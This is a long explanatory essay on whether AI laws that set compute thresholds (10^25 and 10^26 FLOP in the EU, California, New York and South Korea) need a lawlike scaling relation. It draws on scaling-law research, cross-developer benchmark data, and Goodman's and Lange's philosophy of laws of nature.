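# Do compute-based AI rules need a lawlike scaling relation, or only a proxy that can be revised?

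## What is a compute threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, set in an AI law or regulation, against which the computation used to train a model is measured. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on additional legal duties, such as telling a regulator about the model, testing it for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and South Korea set theirs at 10^26, which is ten times higher.

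Legislators worry about what a model can do and the harm that could follow if someone misuses it or it fails. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but its developer can count the operations used to train it and estimate that count in advance. Legislators therefore set thresholds in operations, relying on a connection between the count and the model's abilities. Whether that is sensible depends on how firm the connection is and how long it lasts.

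### Counting the operations

An AI model of the kind these laws cover consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers repeatedly run the model on data, measure its errors and adjust the parameters to reduce those errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for decimal numbers. The laws count this total, which is easy to confuse with chip speed, measured in operations per second.

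Totals of this size call for powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and each step up in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the total by ten. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU's executive body gives developers a formula for the count:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips reach. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s.

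1. Chips times time: 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
2. Times peak speed: the H100 performs up to 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which gives about 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. Times utilisation: at an assumed 50%, the total comes to roughly 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission writes 6.5).

That model is well short of the EU's upper threshold. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of these chips running at 50% would reach 10^25 in a little over 23 days, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

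Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design. For the common type of large language model, it is close to 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with roughly two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. The Commission accepts either method, with an error margin of 30%.

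Researchers and regulators disagree about what belongs in the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of the metric, recommends counting only pre-training, the long run on a huge body of data that gives a model its general abilities. It notes that later fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute and rarely more than 14%. The EU counts fine-tuning too, along with compute used to generate private synthetic data. The Commission leaves out failed experiments, safety testing and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On these 2024 figures, a step that adds little to the total can greatly affect what the model can do.

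### Standing in for something else

Training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of risk. In Heim and Koessler's account, more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these correlations has exceptions, so they call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk.

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases there is no reason to cover. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is a narrow tool even though it was trained with a large amount of compute (10^24 FLOP).

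Under-inclusion is the opposite error, where the rule misses models it should cover. A developer with better training methods might build a model with worrying abilities using less compute than the threshold. Raising the threshold causes more of these misses, and lowering it covers more harmless models.

Both errors appear in the small sample behind the EU's lower figure. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on AI, puts some duties on every "general-purpose" model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its recitals describe such models as having at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. To make this easy to check, the Commission set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP and supported it with the estimated compute of eight models of about that size. One has 3.8 billion parameters but used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million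 parameters but used 1.3 × 10^23, which is above it, because its developer trained it on far more data. The Commission had also changed the figure after a public consultation, when it decided that the small academic models in its first sample were unrepresentative. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and treats 10^23 as only an indication, so a general model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose and a narrow one above it does not.

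### What crossing the line sets in motion

Suppose a company plans a very large model for the European market. Because it must reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects it to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the company has to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, with the estimate and the method used to calculate it. If it doesn't, the company has to keep tracking the compute it uses for as long as it develops the model.

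The EU AI Act classifies a model above the threshold as one "with systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it must also produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

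Legally, though, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". A model above 10^25 is presumed to have them unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the underlying risk. An exemption can lapse if the facts change. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

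The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. The legal test therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold used as a proxy for it stays the same until the Commission amends it.

The American states use the compute threshold more bluntly. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), covers "frontier" models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to the law firm ZwillGen, the main duties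 of large developers are to publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million, and dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill, to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly.

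New York's RAISE Act now follows the same plan. According to the law firm Davis Polk, its 10^26 threshold is identical to California's, and both states also count the compute a developer uses to further train an existing model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced New York's original compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also pairs 10^26 with a revenue test. South Korea's statute leaves the number to a presidential decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

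| Regime | Compute number | What crossing it triggers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative only) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption that the provider can contest) | Notification, model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
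| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a published safety framework and risk assessments for the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, with the heaviest again for developers above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's life, and a system for handling incidents | In force since January 2026 |
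| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training plans, security of the model and results of adversarial tests | Rescinded January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None | Voluntary early access for the government to models with advanced cyber abilities | In force |

Unlike the other rows, the last row describes an order with no compute figure. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order, which set a 10^26 threshold, on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Under it, the National Security Agency decides which models to cover by testing what they can do in cyber operations. The order creates no licensing requirement.

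Enforcement of the European rules has just begun. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Opening an inquiry, or deciding its outcome

None of the regimes in the table forbids a model because of its size. A model that crosses the threshold faces scrutiny, paperwork and testing, and any decision about whether it is safe to release comes later and rests on other evidence. A threshold can also determine whether something is acceptable at all. American aviation rules reject an aircraft design if a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing has a probability higher than one in a billion per flight-hour.

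Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort the thresholds now in use for AI by this difference. Risk thresholds, like the aviation figure, limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They would be the ideal basis for deciding whether to proceed, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to use them this way. Capability thresholds specify abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for scrutiny and some precautions, and they reject using compute to decide whether a risky activity may proceed.

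Heim and Koessler give the underlying principle that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and the easier to reverse its consequences should be. If a company's model is at twice the EU threshold but turns out to be mediocre, a filter makes the company file a notification, run some tests and perhaps argue that the model doesn't belong in the class, whereas a ban at the same number would make it give up the model. The filter's mistake does modest damage because a better-informed step follows. A filter only has to flag most of the worrying models for someone to examine, without measuring how dangerous each one is or in what way.

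This tolerance applies only to models above the threshold, where later steps correct mistakes. Models below it may get no further review, since nobody is required to examine them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, but California and New York define a frontier model by compute alone. A compute threshold used as a filter can therefore be loose about including harmless models, but it has to be much stricter about leaving out dangerous ones.

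The line between scrutiny and safety measures is also not always clear. The EU requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to reduce systemic risks as well as study them, which seems to go further than Heim and Koessler recommend. They answer that the codes of practice can tie safeguards to test results. They also accept precautions based on compute alone, such as tight security during training, as long as developers can drop them once the model proves harmless. Heim and Koessler note that similar filters are common outside AI. For example, the EU requires online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society once they reach 45 million monthly users.

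### Why compute, of all things

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful features. Four of them concern practicality:

- **It is measurable.** A developer can calculate one figure from hardware records or from the model's design, cheaply, and the unit does not go out of date as test questions do.
- **It is known early.** Large training runs take tens of thousands of chips and a budget to match, so developers estimate the total before they start. The EU's duty to notify before training ends depends on this.
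- **Outsiders can check it.** A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design.
- **It follows cost.** At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the chips for a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million. A high line therefore spares universities and small firms.

The cost feature weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller organisations. The other three practical features are more durable. Even if compute had no bearing on ability, developers could still measure it in advance and outsiders could still check it.

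The arguments for the remaining two features, unlike those for the others, require compute and capability to rise together. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods will end up with a weaker model. A developer can more easily tune a model to do badly on a particular test than hide how many operations it used. They also argue that compute tracks risk, because more compute reduces a model's error, which increases its capability and therefore the harm it could do. They call this the most important feature and perhaps the most controversial. The evasion argument needs the link between compute and capability to hold only at a given time and for given methods, and Heim and Koessler concede that better methods will, over the years, let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

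Heim and Koessler make a strong comparative case for compute. Capability tests and risk estimates are closer to what the law is meant to address, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the number of users is unknown until release. Compute therefore has no obvious rival as a first filter. This does not establish that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold, or that a number that was right when legislators chose it will remain so. Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually, and they wanted regulators to update the thresholds as it did.

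That advice assumes that regulators can amend the threshold about as fast as the relationship between compute and capability changes. If they can, a rough, temporary relationship might be all the law needs, since each amendment could correct the threshold. Otherwise, the relationship has to hold for years, which takes something closer to a law of nature.

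## What do scaling laws establish, and which part of that does a threshold use?

The evidence that compute and capability rise together begins with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. They give a legal rule less support than the name suggests, because the best-known formulas describe the error of models that one team built by one method, whereas a compute threshold applies to every developer's models and serves as a proxy for what those models can do.

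### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The lower those probabilities, the higher the loss, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They found that loss follows a power law, which means that each time compute grows by the same factor, loss shrinks by the same factor:

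L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer divides it optimally between a larger model and more data. The exponent α, about 0.050, determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The constant C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues say its value has no fundamental meaning, since it depends on details such as how they split text into tokens.

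Because α is so small, improvement is slow:

1. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%.
2. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, a fall of about 21%.
3. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

The formula predicts that loss falls from 1.48 at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 1.32 at the Californian threshold of 10^26. That is roughly the difference between giving the right token a probability of 23% and a probability of 27%. The largest runs behind the formula used only about 10^21 FLOP, judging by model size and data, so the thresholds are about 10,000 and 100,000 times beyond the evidence. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their range, but they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

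Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers of large models did roughly this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one training schedule for every run, which made models trained on less data look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

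The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed treats size and data separately:

L = E + A / P^m + B / D^n

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in the 6 × P × D estimate of compute. A, B, m and n are constants that the researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict human text. A / P^m is the loss added by limited model size, and B / D^n is the loss added by limited data. Extra compute can reduce both of these terms but not E, so the 2020 formula, which has no such minimum, must eventually overstate the gains.

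Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D estimate, the two took about the same compute, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher answered 60.0%. On another large collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. A regulator counting operations would have put the two models in the same class.

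*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructs part of the data behind Hoffmann's 2022 formula and disputes the reported confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, treats any scaling law as a "local empirical model" because the slope can differ between experimental settings.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Both formulas describe pre-training. Since late 2024, developers have improved models a great deal through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The resulting models, called reasoning models, also work through a problem at length before answering, which uses compute every time someone runs them.

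In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers noted that the field had no way of predicting the gains comparable to the one for pre-training, and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The score R starts at R₀ and levels off at A as reinforcement-learning compute C increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. One model's results stayed close to the extrapolated curve when its training was extended to 100,000 GPU-hours.

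Work from October 2026 is more cautious. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most developers run out of compute long before the plateau, so a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds a constant amount to the score, fits about as well. Both formulas match the data they are fitted to almost perfectly. Their forecasts are highly reliable only up to twice the compute in that data, and only for mathematics and average scores; forecasts for coding and planning vary more. The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, much more than the factor of two over which the forecasts are highly reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers tested their fitted laws on runs 10 to 100 times larger and came to doubt that such laws exist for arbitrary training tasks.

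The EU counts the total compute from both kinds of training, but no formula in this work covers that total. Heim and Koessler had argued in 2024 that scaling laws relate performance only to pre-training compute, and so give no empirical basis for duties that depend on a cumulative total.

The training count excludes compute used when a model runs, but that compute affects the scores researchers use to judge capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, list it among the test settings that often heavily affect results. They also found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's best models, all of which were reasoning models.

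### One formula, three relations

Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability number per model. They then related that number to compute:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the model's training compute, and k is the rate at which capability grows with compute. b reflects the quality of the developer's methods, so a higher b means more capability from the same compute. This formula helps separate the several relations that people call "scaling".

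Within one recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data at different scales, b stays fixed and only F changes. Kaplan and Hoffmann studied this case, measuring error instead of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Even within one company, k ranged from 0.20 for Llama 2 to 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the low figure.

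At any one time, b varies across developers because they use different recipes, so two models with the same F can differ widely in capability. A compute threshold relies on this cross-developer relation between F and capability, since a regulator applies a single number to every model on the market, however it was trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses more directly observable measures of capability than compute to predict scores across model families.

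As methods improve over the years, b rises. Ho and colleagues estimate that this drift cuts the compute needed for a given capability severalfold each year, with very wide uncertainty. The rate of drift determines how often legislators must revisit a threshold that was well placed when they chose it.

A precise scaling law for a single training recipe would not be enough to support a compute threshold. Even if every developer knew its own curve precisely, one company's model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could still be more capable than another's trained with 2 × 10^25, because different recipes can produce different capabilities from the same compute. Such a law isn't strictly necessary either. If nearly all the models with worrying abilities in a given year were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold set there works as a filter for that year, even if no one can write a formula relating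 the models' compute to their abilities.

The single-recipe experiments also show that compute helps to produce capability, because researchers deliberately change the compute and hold the rest of the recipe fixed. Without these experiments, the association between compute and capability across developers might only reflect that companies rich enough to buy the most chips also hire the best engineers.

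### How well compute predicts capability across developers

In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) compared models from many companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the rise was 17 points, but the data were much noisier. Both trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them.

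The underlying data show how loose the relation is among models of about the same age. These all came out between April and July 2024, and the figures are from Epoch AI:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
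| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Meta | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

The most capable model in the table also used the most compute, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have flagged it. The same threshold would have flagged GLM-4 but not DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which came out a day earlier and scored seven points higher with about a ninth of the compute. This comparison is approximate because the GLM-4 compute estimate relies on a guess at the model's size and could be off by a factor of ten. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models have the same estimated compute, but the later one scored seven points higher.

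Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a much larger sample in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They attribute 32% of the variation in scores to compute, or 45% among models from ten major developers. Adding release date and developer raises the explained share for the full sample to 53%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models.

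For a given developer and period, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69% on average. The same increase would raise it to only about 61% among the larger half of the major developers' models, and to about 75% among the smaller half. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th, a wider gap than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

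Some of this scatter would matter less to a regulator. Much of the sample consists of modified versions of the same base models. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of the entries derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues give each version the compute of its base model, so compute cannot explain any of the differences among versions of the same base model.

The most encouraging result for thresholds from Mertens and colleagues is that, in their model, growth in training compute alone accounts for the whole improvement between the leading models at the start and end of their data. The score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B, the best performer in the first year, to 85% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last period, while estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The comparison depends heavily on an outside estimate of almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which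 looks too high. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, such a run would cost close to $3 billion, whereas Epoch AI's rough figure for GPT-4.5's pre-training is $200 million. If the true compute were a tenth of the estimate, the same slope would explain about 85% of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without outside estimates like this one, they still found compute to be the largest source of progress at the frontier.

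In these studies, some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better methods, because companies improved their methods over the same years that they trained larger models. Ho and colleagues estimated their slope within single model families for this reason. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their compute, so there is the least evidence about the models that compute-based laws mainly address.

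### A stronger model from less compute

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of its GPT models. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though the exact numbers are uncertain.

GPT-5 was nevertheless the stronger model. Ho and colleagues put it at 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. At their average slope, a developer relying on scaling alone would need about 28 times the compute to close that gap.

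Epoch AI attributes the result to reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. New reinforcement learning methods made the later stage far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. It calls this estimate rough because the data are limited and the figure varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competition with other companies allowed.

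Suppose a model needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which puts it well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If its developer gets the same performance from a tenth of the pre-training, the total falls to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold even though the EU counts both stages. A change of training recipe at one company can therefore move a given level of capability across the threshold, with no change in the scaling law for either recipe.

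Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further gains would again require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Still, GPT-5 fits a longer pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, yet most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

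### From compute to risk

The evidence for the chain that a threshold relies on, from compute through error and capability to risk, weakens with each step.

The step from compute to error is the best established. The relation holds over many orders of magnitude within one training recipe, and Hoffmann and colleagues used it to design Chinchilla before training the model. Its main weakness is that the recipe can change.

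The relation between error and capability is less regular. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines three stages in scoring a multiple-choice question: the log probability a model gives the correct answer, how that probability compares with those of the other listed options, and whether the model chose correctly. The correlation with compute weakened at each stage. A small increase in the probability of the correct answer may leave the model's choice unchanged, or it may change many close answers at once.

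Specialisation adds to the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than their general capability predicted, and several did worse on a test involving images. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on competition mathematics, the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Laws on frontier AI also address particular abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, so compute may predict those abilities less well than it predicts average performance across many benchmarks.

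The link between capability and risk is the most uncertain, and researchers have no fitted formula for it. Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and failures, neither of which is a property of the model. Greater capability does not increase every kind of harm, either. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 unprompted passages from Chinchilla with a similar sample from Gopher and found almost no difference in toxic language, although Chinchilla was a much better model. More precise scaling laws would improve predictions of a model's error, which are already the most reliable part of the argument, but regulators would still need another way to judge how dangerous a given ability is.

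## Why might a rule need a lawlike relation?

In existing models, capability has tended to rise with compute. But a statute applies to future models, and developers will build those knowing what it requires. Philosophers call a general statement lawlike if, like the laws of physics, it supports conclusions about cases nobody has examined, and even about cases that never happen. If the relation between compute and capability is only a pattern in past models, a legislator who relies on it may burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

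### From past models to future ones

Legislators cannot wait until they have seen every danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed in existing ones. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) notes that no model then in use met the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Any argument for that number therefore had to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones that did not exist.

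The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why a record of past cases does not always justify a conclusion about new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the problem with the statements "All pieces of copper conduct electricity" and "All men in this room are third sons". Finding that one piece of copper conducts is evidence about the next piece, but finding that one man in the room is a third son is no evidence about the man beside him. The two statements have the same form, so their form can't explain why examples support one and not the other.

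Goodman made the problem harder with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colors for any emerald first examined after the date. Banning words that mention a date does not help, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman answered that people should prefer the words they have long used to make predictions.

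The evidence on compute fits a similar pair of statements:

- Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are among the most capable.
- Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are among the most capable until the end of 2026, and ordinary after that.

Every model released before the end of 2026 that supports one of these hypotheses also supports the other. The dated version is absurd for emeralds, but it may be closer to the truth for compute, because developers keep making larger training runs and finding better methods. The American figure had another weakness. Goodman held that nobody may project a hypothesis with no positive instances, and in 2024 "models above 10^26 are dangerous" had none.

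Taken strictly, this view would rule out any prediction that does not rest on a possible law of nature. The philosopher Marc Lange (1999), in *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?*, considers it mistaken. Someone who picks one pear from a tree and finds it ripe can reasonably conclude that the other pears are ripe, although this is not a law of nature. The picker knows that the pears have all had roughly the same weather and that such conditions determine ripeness. For the same reason, the conclusion does not extend to a pear on the same tree that someone had kept in very different conditions.

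Scaling experiments show that more compute produces a better model when the method stays the same. This supports generalizing from some models to others that developers train within a year or two of them by similar methods. The generalization may not hold for a new kind of model. Hooker thinks it unlikely that any prediction about compute based on the designs in use before deep neural networks remained true after 2012.

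The difficulty with this reply is that the picker knows where her conclusion stops applying because she knows what makes pears ripen. Lange allows scientists to bet, without such knowledge, that what holds for some members of a category holds for the others. His example is from psychiatry. The American diagnostic manual then in use classified a patient as autistic on the basis of eight symptoms from a list of sixteen, with a minimum number from each of three groups. Two patients could qualify without sharing a single symptom, yet psychiatrists took one patient's response to a drug as evidence about the other's. Such a bet has to cover every case in the category, including merely possible ones, because the scientist has no grounds for leaving any out. Legislators can't make this kind of bet about compute, since they already know that methods change. Like the pear-picker, they have to decide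 which models and which years their evidence covers.

### What developers would do under the rule

Past models reflect choices that developers made before anyone regulated compute. Once a threshold exists, some developers may choose differently, for instance by keeping a training run just below it. A legislator therefore relies on the claim that if a company had used less compute, its model would have been weaker.

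Laws of nature support claims about what would happen if circumstances changed, and accidental truths often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two generalisations, that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are. The first merely happens to be true, but nobody could make a uranium sphere that large because uranium has a critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Both generalisations have always held, but only the one about uranium would survive a determined attempt to break it, and a costly regulation gives people a reason to make such attempts.

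Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, argues that laws differ from accidents in kind, not merely by holding under more changes. An accident can still hold under a change that would make a law false. In his example, President Clinton has a policy of putting only dimes in a certain pocket. If someone had offered him a quarter to put there, he would have refused. He would still have refused if a body on Jupiter had also accelerated the year before with no force acting on it, though Newton's first law of motion would then have been false.

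Lange distinguishes laws from accidental truths by a property he calls stability. It applies to sets of truths that include everything that follows from their members, leaving aside statements about which truths are laws. Such a set is stable if all its members would still have been true under every supposition that is logically consistent with the whole set. The laws of nature form a stable set, as do two trivial sets, the truths of logic and the set of all truths. Lange argues that no other set containing an accidental truth is stable.

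His example is a book of matches that nobody ever strikes:

1. Add "all the matches in this book stay unlit" to the laws of nature.
2. Suppose that someone had struck one. This is consistent with the set, since a struck match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, and nothing in the set guarantees either.
3. In fact the matches were dry and there was oxygen, so the match would have lit.
4. The added statement would then have been false, and the set is not stable.

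The relation behind a compute threshold fails in the same way. Suppose every model with worrying abilities in a given year took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If a developer had found a training method ten times more efficient, it might well have built such a model below the threshold. That discovery is consistent with both the laws of physics and the statement about that year's models. It is also a realistic possibility, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was very likely less compute. In Lange's terms the relation is an accident, even though compute does help to cause capability.

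But nearly every regularity that engineers and doctors use would fail this test too. The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Ronald Giere even deny that there are any laws of nature, and if they are right, requiring one would disqualify every regulation. Lange points out that any accidental truth holds under some range of changes. Clinton's habit, for example, is a good guide for someone offering him a quarter, but perhaps not for someone offering a cheque for a huge campaign contribution, which he might put in the pocket.

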